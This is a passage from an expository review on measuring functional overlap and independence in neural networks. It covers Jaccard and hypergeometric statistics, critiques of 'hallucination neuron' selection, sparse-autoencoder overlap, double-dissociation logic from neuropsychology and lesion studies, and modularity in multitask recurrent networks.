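An index of 0.33 between two dense sets therefore doesn't indicate special sharing, and an index of 0.005 between two sparse sets doesn't indicate that the network separates them. The same index can also correspond to different amounts of overlap relative to chance. In a layer of 10,000 units, two sets of 1,000 that share 100 units have an index of 0.053, which is the chance level. Two sets of 100 that share 10 units have the same index, but their overlap is ten times what chance would produce. For sets of a and b units in a layer of N, the expected number of shared units is ab/N. The ratio of observed to expected shared units is easier to compare across studies than the index.

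### The hypergeometric test and its null hypothesis

The hypergeometric test gives the probability of sharing at least a certain number of units by chance. If we hold one set of a units fixed and draw b units at random from all N without replacement, the probability that exactly k of them belong to the fixed set is

P(k) = C(a, k) × C(N − a, b − k) / C(N, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The p-value is the sum of P(k) over the observed number and all larger ones.

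In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied the test to neurons that predict whether a language model's answer is false. Their main model, Gemma 3 4B, has 34 layers with 10,240 candidate neurons each, or 348,160 in all. They selected 10 neurons using one set of questions and 4 using another, and the two selections shared one neuron. Each of 4 random draws has a 10/348,160 probability of matching one of the 10 neurons, so the probability of at least one match is about 40/348,160, or roughly 1 in 10,000. Cavus and colleagues report 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and label the overlap significant. The Jaccard index is 1/13, or 0.077.

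The small p-value rules out only that both selections were uniform draws from the whole model. Methods that look for informative neurons don't sample uniformly. They favour some layers over others, and they favour neurons with large or variable activations over those that are nearly always silent. If both selections had come entirely from one layer, the chance of sharing at least one neuron would be about 40/10,240, or 1 in 256. If both had come from the same 400 unusually active neurons, it would be about 10%. The test would give the same p-value in all these cases because it uses only the sizes of the sets and the total number of neurons.

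Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the same 12 neurons for every data set, often at many positions in the text. These neurons are always active, and the researchers removed them from the circuits because they seemed to carry no useful information about the task. Suppose two circuits of 200 neurons each shared only these 12. In a model with about 459,000 neurons, chance would give an expected overlap of about 0.09 neurons, so the hypergeometric p-value would be below 10⁻²⁰, even though the circuits shared only neurons that appear in every circuit.

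A better null hypothesis matches the random neurons to the selected ones. We can replace each selected neuron in both sets with a random one from the same layer that is active about as often and as strongly, then count the neurons the two new sets share. We repeat this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of repetitions with at least as many shared neurons as the real sets. If a model has only a few always-active neurons, the random sets will also share many of them, so this overlap will no longer seem unusual.

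Matching also has a drawback, since an always-active neuron may be necessary for both functions, and removing it could damage both. A comparison with matched neurons measures how much two functions share beyond the network's general-purpose components. The raw count includes those components, so it is still relevant for predicting the side effects of an edit.

### Five checks on "hallucination neurons"

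Cavus and colleagues responded to a claim by Gao and others (2025) that very small sets of neurons both predict and help control hallucination, a language model's tendency to produce false statements. To select such neurons, they sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model always or never answered correctly. They measured each neuron's relative contribution to its layer's output and, using these measurements, trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of question. They used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero, and selected the neurons whose weights were not zero.

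This procedure chose 9 neurons for TriviaQA (general trivia), 8 for BioASQ (biomedical questions) and 4 for NQ-Open (questions typed into a search engine). On new questions, the classifiers scored 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The neurons thus carry information about hallucination, especially for biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues then proposed five checks on whether these neurons are special. For TriviaQA, they ran the correlation, resampling, ranking and data-set overlap checks on a repeat of the experiment, which selected 10 neurons instead of 9.

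| What they checked | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | Above about 30% | 19 of 22 |
| Average Jaccard index between selections from resampled training data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 (TriviaQA), 0.69 (BioASQ), 0.45 (NQ-Open) |
| Share of selected neurons that also rank at the top in a dense classifier | Below 50% | 10%, 25%, 0% |
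| Effect of suppressing them, compared with random neurons in the same layers | No larger effect | Accuracy on TriviaQA 47.2% after suppression, 49.6% before |
| Jaccard index between selections for different data sets | Average near zero | 0.286, 0.077 and 0 |

In the correlation check, 7 of 10 neurons for TriviaQA and all 12 for the other data sets correlated closely with at least one neuron outside the selection, so the selected neurons were rarely the only ones carrying their signal. With 348,160 candidates, many randomly chosen neurons might also have a close match, so the check would be more informative if it included the rate for random neurons.

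For the resampling check, Cavus and colleagues drew five new training sets from the original examples with replacement and repeated the selection on each. The average index for NQ-Open was 0.45, so two selections typically shared less than half of their combined neurons. The next check used a dense classifier with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and leaves many neurons with small non-zero weights. None of the four neurons selected for NQ-Open was among the dense classifier's four highest-ranked neurons.

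Suppressing the nine neurons for TriviaQA lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. Cavus and colleagues found the drop statistically significant, but they compared the suppressed model with the intact one, not with a model in which random neurons were suppressed. They list 48.2% as the random baseline. If this is the accuracy after suppressing random neurons, as it appears to be, suppressing neurons from the same layers that had nothing to do with hallucination would have caused more than half of the drop. The study also did not test whether the suppression damaged other abilities.

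The selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons predict hallucination, but that the evidence does not support the stronger claim that these specific neurons encode it. They acknowledge that the thresholds in the table are rules of thumb. Both of their models also belong to the Gemma family. Still, the correlation, resampling and ranking results mostly missed the thresholds by a wide margin, and all suggest that the classifier selects a few neurons from an interchangeable group.

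### How selection can hide or create overlap

An L1 penalty picks arbitrarily among neurons that carry the same signal. If two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on their signal, the L1 penalty is 1 whether one neuron has all the weight or each has half, so a small amount of noise can determine which neuron is selected. The L2 penalty is 1² = 1 for a single neuron but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an even split, so it spreads the weight. In a group of 50 nearly identical neurons, each would get only about a fiftieth of the weight, and perhaps none would rank highly. The two classifiers can therefore select very different neurons even if both detect the same signal.

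Sparse classifiers can hide overlap when they choose arbitrarily among interchangeable neurons. Suppose two functions use the same ten signals, each carried by five interchangeable neurons. If a sparse classifier for each function picks one neuron per signal at random, the two picks for each signal agree with probability 1/5. The selections will share about 2 of their 10 neurons, for a Jaccard index of 2/18, or 0.11, although the functions use the same signals.

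Something like this probably happened with BioASQ and NQ-Open. Their selections had no neurons in common, but the classifier trained on NQ-Open scored 0.81 on BioASQ, higher than its 0.70 on new questions from NQ-Open. The classifier trained on BioASQ scored only 0.65 on NQ-Open. The two data sets must share some information about hallucination, or neither classifier would transfer, but an index of 0 does not reflect this.

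The resampling results also provide a more realistic maximum than 1 against which to compare the index of 0.286 between TriviaQA and BioASQ. Repeated selections within each data set reached only 0.47 and 0.69, so this selection method would probably not give an index near 1 even if the two data sets involved exactly the same neurons.

Selection can also create overlap that does not reflect shared function. Suppose the network uses neuron x for grammar and neuron y for arithmetic, and x and y correlate strongly on the chosen inputs. The arithmetic classifier may select x instead of y, and x then appears on both lists although only grammar depends on it. A confounding variable can have the same effect. If the harder examples in both tasks are longer, both classifiers may select a neuron that tracks length.

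One remedy is to group strongly correlated neurons before counting, and to treat two selections as overlapping if they contain members of the same group. This would recover the shared signals in the example with five neurons per signal. But neurons that correlate on one set of inputs may not correlate on another, and may affect later layers differently. Cavus and colleagues propose a related control for interventions, which compares the selected neurons with random members of the same correlated groups, but they leave it for future work. Without such a control, the suppression experiment cannot show that the selected neurons matter more than the neurons they correlate with.

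### Overlap among autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders should reduce overlap because each feature is meant to track one thing. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B with five data sets whose examples belong to known categories, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For each category, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They measured overlap by dividing the number of units on every category's list by the number on at least one, which extends the Jaccard index to more than two sets.

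For the four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the model's own activations and 18% in an autoencoder with some 16,000 features. An autoencoder with 65,000 features had less overlap still on every data set. Fereidouni and colleagues repeated the comparison with cut-offs that let different numbers of units into each list:

| Categories and cut-off | Model's own units | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
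|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parts of speech, strict | 42% | 19% | 13% |
| 4 parts of speech, loose | 52% | 26% | 17% |
| 7 kinds of named entity, strict | 24% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 7 kinds of named entity, loose | 34% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| 14 encyclopedia topics, strict | 12% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 14 encyclopedia topics, loose | 21% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The order of the three columns never changes, but the percentages do. The percentages are also not comparable between data sets, because a unit counts only if it appears in every category's list, which is harder with 14 categories than with 4.

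The overlap expected by chance is also lower for the autoencoders. A list of 80 is 3.5% of the 2,304 units in the model's activation vector, but only 0.5% of 16,000 features and 0.1% of 65,000. This difference cannot explain much of the result, because four random lists of 80 would almost never have a unit in common even in the model's own activations. Units that are strongly active on every input are a more likely source of the overlap, since ranking by average activation puts them near the top whether or not they distinguish nouns from verbs. Ranking by the difference in activation between categories would show how much overlap remains without them.

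Counting all active units instead of the top 80 would not give a useful comparison between the model and the two autoencoders. Every unit in the model is active on every input, so the overlap would always be complete. The count is informative for the autoencoders because only 116 and 93 of their features are active on an average input. Comparing a dense representation with a sparse one therefore requires a cut-off, and the result depends partly on the researcher's choice of cut-off.

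A unit on several categories' lists may still distinguish between those categories. If a neuron's activation is around 50 for sports news and around 100 for business news, it is strongly active for both, but its value differs enough to tell them apart. Fereidouni and colleagues measure this with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution in every category and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. For example, a unit that is on in 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles, and otherwise off, scores 0.73. The average over units was between 0.31 and 0.41 in the model's own activations, and between 0.45 and 0.71 in the larger autoencoder. Some of this difference may come from sparsity, because a unit that is active for only one category scores 1.

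The autoencoders' advantage also depends on which of the model's units they are compared with. Fereidouni and colleagues used the entries of the residual stream, whose individual axes have no special role. Arora and colleagues used neurons immediately after the nonlinear function in each layer, where the architecture does give individual axes a special role. They looked for the smallest circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that could choose between singular and plural verbs when they held every unit outside it at its average. About 200 of these neurons were enough for nearly perfect performance, which made the circuits as small as those built from autoencoder features. Circuits built from the layers' outputs, after the network had mixed the neurons together, were about 100 times larger, although the method for ranking units also affected the results. These counts measure the size of one circuit, not the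 overlap between two, but they suggest that a study of overlap should include these neurons before crediting an autoencoder with separating functions that the network had mixed.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether lower overlap made it easier to remove one category without harming the others. In the 16,000-feature autoencoder, they set the most active features for one part of speech to zero. Accuracy fell by 0.617 for the target and by the same amount on average for the other three, so the removal was not selective. The same procedure on the model's own units reduced accuracy by 0.710 for the target and 0.594 for the others, so this removal was slightly selective despite the greater overlap. They used a different cut-off to choose the units for removal, so the overlap among those units may have been higher than 18%.

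Across all data sets and autoencoders for Gemma, complete removal was more selective with autoencoder features in 19 of 40 comparisons. A gentler method, which reduced each activation according to how typical it was of the target category, was more selective with autoencoder features in 38 of 40. The benefit of the autoencoder therefore depended on the kind of intervention, and this dependence cannot be found by counting shared units.

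## What selective damage can prove

Researchers have to damage a network and test two of its functions to find out whether one would survive the loss of the other. Neuropsychologists have reasoned from this kind of evidence for decades, studying patients with brain injuries from strokes, surgery or accidents. They learned much about the limits of this evidence by damaging artificial networks, whose connections they knew in full.

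### The argument from two patients

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked what follows if damage to the temporal lobes impairs a patient's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This pattern is called a single dissociation. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that it might mean the temporal lobes serve vision and not touch, but they could also serve both if the visual ability is easier to disrupt. Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could still tell things apart by sight but no longer by touch. Vision being easier to disrupt could not explain why this patient had lost the ability by touch instead. Teuber called the combined pattern a double dissociation and thought it was necessary for conclusive proof of a specific function.

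The simplest alternative explanation of a single dissociation is that one task is harder. In a 1988 book, the psychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This pattern does not justify inferring a separate system for each kind of word. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the similar example of someone with a damaged knee, who may walk normally but run badly, although both activities use the knee.

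A single dissociation can also arise because one function depends on the other. After surgery on both temporal lobes, patient HM could still repeat short lists of digits but could not form new long-term memories. This fit the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory, because HM might have lost only the later stage. Patient KF had the opposite problem. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, but he learned new material normally. According to Davies, KF's case shifted support towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

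Reading provides a classic double dissociation. Readers have to learn how to pronounce each irregular word, such as "pint", but they can pronounce an invented word such as "slint" by applying general rules. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) compares two patients. KT read all regular and invented words correctly, but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. One explanation is that people have two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and one that applies rules, and each patient had damage to a different one.

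### Two tasks that share one resource

Two patients can appear to form a double dissociation even if both tasks rely on the same system. Suppose that damage reduces a single resource, such as the number of working units. Task 1 tolerates moderate damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily:

| Damage | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 correct | 100% | 98% | 90% | 20% | 5% |
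| Task 2 correct | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

A patient with 40% damage scores 90% on task 1 and 60% on task 2. A patient with 60% damage scores 20% on task 1 and 40% on task 2. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, but the only difference between them is the amount of damage. Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact.

To rule out a single resource as the explanation, Shallice compared the patients with each other on each task. In the table, the first patient outperforms the second on both tasks. Shallice's stricter criterion requires each patient to outperform the other on one task. A single resource cannot produce that pattern, provided that losing some of it never improves performance. If patient A does better than patient B on task 1, A must have more of the resource left, but if B does better on task 2, B must have more.

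Two patients who meet this criterion may still not have damage to separate systems. Davies considers a system with two parts that both tasks need. If task 1 relies more on one part and task 2 on the other, partial damage to a different part in each patient can meet the criterion. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, adds that two tasks might share everything except a tiny specialised component each. Similarly, some people are allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and others the reverse, but this does not imply that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

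In another of Chater's examples, both tasks use the same parts to the same degree. A person normally stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit. This double dissociation comes entirely from the back-up strategies. A neural network could behave the same way if it had spare copies of a signal for one task but not for the other.

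### Plaut's network

David Plaut (1995) used a neural network to show that a double dissociation does not have to mean that each task has its own separate part. He wanted to explain why some patients lose mainly abstract words, such as "role", while at least one lost mainly concrete words, such as "rope". The network, which he developed with Shallice, read 40 words, half concrete and half abstract. It had 32 input units for letters in particular positions. These connected through 10 hidden units to 98 units for features of a word's meaning, which connected through another 10 hidden units to 61 units for speech sounds. The meaning units and the sound units each exchanged activity with a "clean-up" layer of 10 units, which corrected errors over several steps.

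Concrete words had an average of 18.2 features of meaning, and abstract words only 4.7. With so many features, concrete words activated the clean-up units strongly and came to rely on them. Abstract words depended more on the direct path from letters to meaning. However, all the connections helped to process both kinds of word. Lesions at two sites had opposite effects, much like the injuries of two patients, PW and CAV:

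| | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network without 20% of its letter-to-hidden connections | 53% | 25% |
| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network without 70% of its meaning-to-clean-up connections | 28% | 43% |

The network's scores are averages over 50 random lesions. They meet Shallice's criterion because the network read one kind of word better after one type of lesion than after the other, and the reverse was true for the other kind of word. But the clean-up lesion had to be severe, since the network still read 79% of each kind when the lesion removed only 20% of the connections.

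Bullinaria thinks this result conflicts with the usual inference only because people define "module" differently. Some psychologists reserve the word for innate components that are closed to outside information, while others require neither property. The two sites in Plaut's network do have different functions, since one produces a first estimate of a word's meaning and the other refines it. A researcher could therefore correctly infer from the scores that the network had two functionally different parts, but would be wrong to conclude that one part was for concrete words and the other for abstract words.

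The lesions also fall well short of showing functional independence. The intact network read every word correctly. The first lesion lowered its accuracy by 47 percentage points on concrete words, the kind that lesion supposedly spared, and the second lowered it by 57 points on abstract words. Each lesion impaired reading of one kind of word more than the other, but neither would work for an engineer who wanted to remove one ability and keep the other.

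Malharin and colleagues tested whether a simpler network would behave similarly. It had only letter units and meaning units, with one set of connections from letters to meaning and another among the meaning units. They trained ten versions, copied each ten times to make 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from one set or the other. After damage between letters and meaning, most simulated patients made larger errors on abstract words, but at every level of damage some made larger errors on concrete words. Damage among the meaning units nearly always harmed concrete words more.

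Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results at the first site as a double dissociation from damage to a single part. This is a lenient criterion, because random variation between lesions would give some patients a slight effect in the less common direction. The consistent effect at the second site is more convincing and suggests that even this network divides the work between its two sets of connections.

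### When single units act as modules

Random variation matters most in small networks. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) damaged small networks trained on two tasks and considered how the resulting dissociations would scale up. In 1995 they concluded that, apart from artefacts of small scale, a network without modules produces only single dissociations. When they enlarged the networks, apparent double dissociations became single ones.

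Bullinaria explains this by looking at what each hidden unit contributes to an output. An output unit adds up its inputs, each of which is a hidden unit's activation multiplied by the connection weight, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. In his simulations, an output that should be 1 counts as correct if it exceeds 0.9, which requires a total above 2.2. Suppose three hidden units contribute 8, −7 and 3. The total is 4 and the output is 0.98. Removing the first unit changes the total to −4 and the output to 0.02, which reverses the answer. If 100 units contribute 0.04 each, the total is also 4, but the answer remains correct until about 45 of them are removed.

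In the small network, a single lesion can therefore destroy one item and leave another intact, and a different lesion can do the reverse. To measure this risk, Bullinaria divided each contribution by the total. In networks with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, many contributions were larger than the total when there were 30 hidden units, but very few were when there were 100. He estimates that avoiding these artefacts can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for learning the task.

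Bullinaria calls these effects artefacts because he uses small networks as models of the brain, which has far more neurons. They are less clearly artefacts for a researcher who wants to understand the small network itself, because if removing one unit reliably destroys one function and spares another, that is a real property of the network. The researcher still has to check that the result holds across many test items, since an erratic effect on a few items is not evidence about a whole function.

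### Frequency, regularity and damage everywhere

Large networks still produce single dissociations, which Bullinaria attributes to how networks learn. Training on one item changes weights that other items use. In his model of reading, training on "dint" improved the pronunciation of "tint", while training on "pint" made it worse. Regular items reinforce one another, so the network learns them faster than irregular ones. It also learns frequent items faster than rare ones because it is trained on them more often.

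To separate the two effects, Bullinaria trained the network with 100 hidden units on two sets of 100 regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and two sets of 10 irregular items, which had random answers. One set of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the other. The network learned the frequent regular items first, and by the end of training their totals were furthest past the threshold of 2.2. The items learned first tended to be the last to fail, whether he removed connections, removed hidden units or scaled down all the weights.

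Suppose a regular item has a total of 10 and an irregular one a total of 4. Before damage, the network gets both right, so an accuracy test shows no difference between them. If damage shrinks every total in proportion, the irregular item fails once its total falls below 2.2, which is 55% of its original size. The regular item doesn't fail until its total falls below 22% of its original size. Between those two levels of damage, the network gets only the regular item right, even though the damage is the same everywhere.

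How often items appear in training can reverse this order. Virginia Marchman (1993) trained a network to produce past tenses and found that irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones. Bullinaria attributes this to her training data, in which irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often. In his own network, frequent irregular items initially withstood damage better than rare regular ones, but the order reversed as damage increased. This reversal is a resource artefact like the one in the earlier table.

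Bullinaria then produced a strong double dissociation by randomly damaging a network with no separate parts, which he and Chater had earlier thought impossible. He trained the network on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, light damage destroyed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. This happened whether he removed hidden units or connections, but performance fell at different rates. Heavy damage of one kind could therefore leave more regular items intact than light damage of the other kind. With the right amounts of each, the network missing hidden units did better on one set of items and the network missing connections did better on the other.

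This result required a careful balance of frequency, regularity and two kinds of damage. Bullinaria notes that part of this balance may arise naturally in languages, because irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often. An accidental result may therefore be less unlikely than it seems. The same link between irregularity and frequency could be a problem for a study of language models that compares common exceptions with rarer examples of a rule.

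McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, obtained opposite deficits more easily by applying two very different impairments to the same kind of network while it learned past tenses. With 80% of its connections missing, the network produced 75% of regular forms and 22% of exceptions correctly. When it had all its connections but the regular ending was missing from 60% of its training examples, it scored 38% on regular forms and 97% on exceptions. The intact network, which used a single system for both, scored 100% on each. These results illustrate how strongly a dissociation can depend on the kind of damage, but they do not predict the effect of damaging a trained network, because the impairments acted during learning.

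### Evidence rather than proof

Davies thinks these counterexamples refute only the idea that a double dissociation logically implies separate modules. He argues that neuropsychologists do not need such a rule, since they can ask which theory best explains the pattern, as scientists do with other evidence. Chater also rejects the general rule, but he thinks that patients can still provide strong evidence against particular theories. Even a single dissociation is informative if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it. For example, some networks have difficulty reproducing the deficit of patients such as WB, who lost the ability to read invented words aloud.

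In Bayesian terms, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the double dissociation is if there are two systems than if there is one. Let T₂ be the theory with two systems, T₁ the theory with one, and DD the observed double dissociation. Then

P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)].

The first ratio on the right is the strength of the evidence, and the second is how the theories compared beforehand.

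Davies takes an estimate of P(DD | T₁) from an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow (2006). They trained one network to produce English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of the network's connections. They counted a function as intact if it kept at least 95% of its original performance and as impaired if it kept 50% or less. Regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired in 126 copies, and one copy showed the reverse. The probability that two random lesions form a double dissociation is therefore about 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or 1.3 in a million, which matches Davies's figure.

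Davies suggests estimating P(DD | T₂) by applying the same damage to a network with one route for regular verbs and another for irregular ones. Suppose the estimate were 1 in 100,000. The double dissociation would then be nearly 8 times as probable with two routes as with one. But if other evidence had already made the single-route theory 20 times as probable as the two-route theory, it would still be more than twice as probable after taking the double dissociation into account.

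Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the lesions do not overlap. Teuber's definition required damage in different places, but later neuropsychologists dropped this condition and compared only the patients' performance. Researchers working with artificial networks can always meet the condition because they choose which units to remove. The 2026 paper *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* applies the same standard to subspaces, which it ablates instead of groups of neurons.

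### Controls for lesion experiments

These results suggest that researchers who want to infer functional independence from damage to a network should match the two tasks for difficulty. Equal accuracy before the damage is not enough, because items with totals of 4 and 10 can both be correct. Researchers should also compare how close the correct answers are to failing, for example by measuring how much higher the network scores them than the alternatives. The test items should be similar in frequency and in other properties that affect learning, such as how consistently they follow a rule.

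Researchers should also increase the damage in steps and test both functions at each step. One severe lesion cannot show whether the two performance curves cross, and Plaut's reversal was barely visible until he had removed about half of the connections to the clean-up units. The full curves let researchers check whether each lesioned network does better than the other on one task, as Shallice required, and how much the supposedly spared function loses. Researchers should also use the same kind of damage for both functions. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) note that modellers have often assumed that removing units, removing connections and adding noise have equivalent effects, but Bullinaria's strong double dissociation depended on a difference between two of these methods.

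As with the "hallucination neurons", researchers should compare how a targeted lesion and random lesions of the same size in the same layers affect both functions. The language-model experiments in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) average over three random draws. If the targeted lesion also harms the other function more than the random ones do, the chosen units matter for that function too.

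A single lesion of each kind is also too few to prove independence. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations in a single-route network are the two tails of a bell curve of lesion outcomes, so anyone who tries enough lesions will find both. At the rates in Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment, 10,000 random lesions would almost certainly include the common dissociation and have about an even chance of including the rare one, although the rate for the rare one is based on a single case. Researchers should therefore report how many lesions they tried and the full range of results. The relative frequency of the two dissociations is also informative. In Plunkett and Bandelow's single-route network, one was 126 times as common as the other, whereas they would expect a more even balance from a network with two routes.

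## Small networks trained on several tasks

Lesion experiments are easier to control in a small network that researchers have trained themselves. They designed the tasks, so they know which steps two tasks share. They can test every unit, and they can retrain the network from new starting weights to see whether a result recurs. Most of the networks in this section have between 50 and 256 units. In Bullinaria's small networks, a single unit could decide the answer to a single item, which produced misleading double dissociations. For this reason, it matters that the experiments in this section score whole tasks over many trials.

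Much of this work uses recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at each time step. Yang and others (2019) trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. One set of inputs specifies the task, and others present stimuli, each with a direction on a circle. The network usually has to respond with a direction. In the Anti task, the correct response is the direction opposite to the stimulus. In DM1, a decision-making task, the network receives two stimuli at once and must give the direction of the stronger one.

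### Fractional task variance

To find out which tasks a unit serves, Yang and others presented many different stimuli in each task and measured how much the unit's activity varied between them. They then compared tasks in pairs. If Vᵢ(A) is the variance of unit i in task A, its fractional task variance is

FTVᵢ(A, B) = (Vᵢ(A) − Vᵢ(B)) / (Vᵢ(A) + Vᵢ(B)).

A unit with a variance of 0.09 in Anti and 0.01 in DM1 scores 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. The score is 1 if the unit varies only in the first task, −1 if it varies only in the second, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A score of 0.5 means the variance is three times as large in the first task.

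The formula uses only the ratio of the variances, so a nearly silent unit with variances of 0.0009 and 0.0001 also scores 0.8. Yang and others therefore excluded units that hardly varied in any task. The measure also misses units whose activity is constant across stimuli, such as a unit that only signals which task is under way, even if the network cannot do the task without it.

The scores also depend on the choice of axes. In the earlier example of two neurons with activations (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, suppose that a varies only in task A, b varies only in task B, and their variances are equal. Both neurons then score 0, which looks like complete sharing, although a and b are functionally independent.

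### Clusters and the activation function

After training, the units in Yang's main networks formed clusters, and the units in each cluster varied in the same group of tasks. Removing a cluster mostly harmed performance on those tasks. To see when clusters form, Yang and others trained 256 networks with different settings and kept those that had learned every task. The activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its activity, had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had over five clusters. The other networks used tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, or a rectified tanh, which replaces the negative values with zero. About 80% of the networks with one of these functions had only two clusters, the smallest number the method could return.

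Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, suggest why a network might use separate units for different computations. Computations that might interfere with each other need orthogonal subspaces. When activity cannot be negative, two patterns are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both, because every product in their dot product is zero or positive. When negative activity is allowed, patterns can share units and still be orthogonal, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. The non-negativity constraint, together with a penalty on activity, therefore favours separate units, much as in the efficient codes of Dorrell and colleagues.

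This explanation is probably incomplete. The rectified tanh is never negative either, but it did not produce many clusters. Unlike ReLU and softplus, it levels off at 1, which may also matter. The simplest recurrent networks never learned all 20 tasks with either version of tanh, so the cluster counts for both come from a more complicated architecture.

Driscoll and colleagues think tanh networks do have clusters, but along directions that mix units. Their evidence is that the same parts of different tasks resembled one another both in tanh networks and in the other networks. This shows that the networks related the tasks in similar ways, but it doesn't show that anyone could remove one task from a tanh network and keep another.

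### Tasks that share some of their steps

Even where clusters exist, they do not correspond neatly to tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks and looked for the mechanism behind each step. A recurrent network can remember a stimulus after it disappears because some patterns of activity, called fixed points, stay the same from one time step to the next. For tasks that required the network to remember a direction, the fixed points formed a ring, and each position stored one direction. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

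To test whether two tasks used the same motif, they changed the input that specifies the task from one task's value to the other's in small steps, and located the fixed points at each step. They counted the motif as shared if the relevant fixed points moved smoothly. A sudden jump suggested separate motifs, although they noted that a different path between the two inputs might have avoided the jump.

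One network's tasks included responding towards a remembered direction and responding away from it. The network used different fixed points for these two tasks while the stimulus was present, but it used the same ring in both to remember the direction and to respond. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also reused motifs across tasks, so limited capacity, which drives sharing in superposition, cannot be the whole explanation.

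The effects of lesions also matched these steps. Removing one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, activity during the stimulus hardly changed, but the network could no longer rotate the ring to a position where it affected the output. Removing another cluster harmed tasks that required a response away from the stimulus, but left the equivalent tasks with a response towards it mostly intact. The boundaries between clusters were partly arbitrary, and for two of the six lesions Driscoll and colleagues combined a pair of neighbouring clusters.

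A single overlap figure for two tasks can average over steps that are entirely shared and steps that are entirely separate. Whether the tasks are functionally independent then depends on which step is damaged.

### Reordering, rotating and stretching

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla test whether tasks in tanh networks can be separated along mixed directions. They multiply the network's activations h by a matrix Q, giving z = Qh, and divide z into a block for task A, a block for task B, and a residual block for everything else. They call a network modular at a given level if removing each task's block harms that task but not the other.

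The levels allow different choices of Q. At the unit level, Q can only reorder the units, so each block is a set of whole units. At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the activation space, so the blocks can mix units but must be at right angles to each other. At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number, which is the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest. Each level includes the one before it, since reordering units is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is invertible with a condition number of 1.

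A small example shows what the linear level adds. Suppose feature a lies along the direction (1, 0) and feature b along (0.6, 0.8), so that

h₁ = a + 0.6b and h₂ = 0.8b.

Later parts of the network can compute a as h₁ − 0.75h₂ and b as 1.25h₂. With a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are 3.6 and 0.8. Setting h₂ to zero removes b but raises the computed value of a from 3 to 3.6. No rotation of the coordinates avoids this problem for both features. If we instead use the computed values of a and b as coordinates, set b to zero and convert back, the activations become 3 and 0, which removes b and leaves a at 3.

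The matrix that does this has a condition number of 2. If the two directions were 1 degree apart, the condition number would be about 115. With no limit on the condition number, a linear map could separate any two directions that are not exactly parallel, but separating nearly parallel ones would greatly magnify small errors. Success at the linear level is therefore weaker evidence of separation when the condition number is very high.

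### How the blocks are trained and removed

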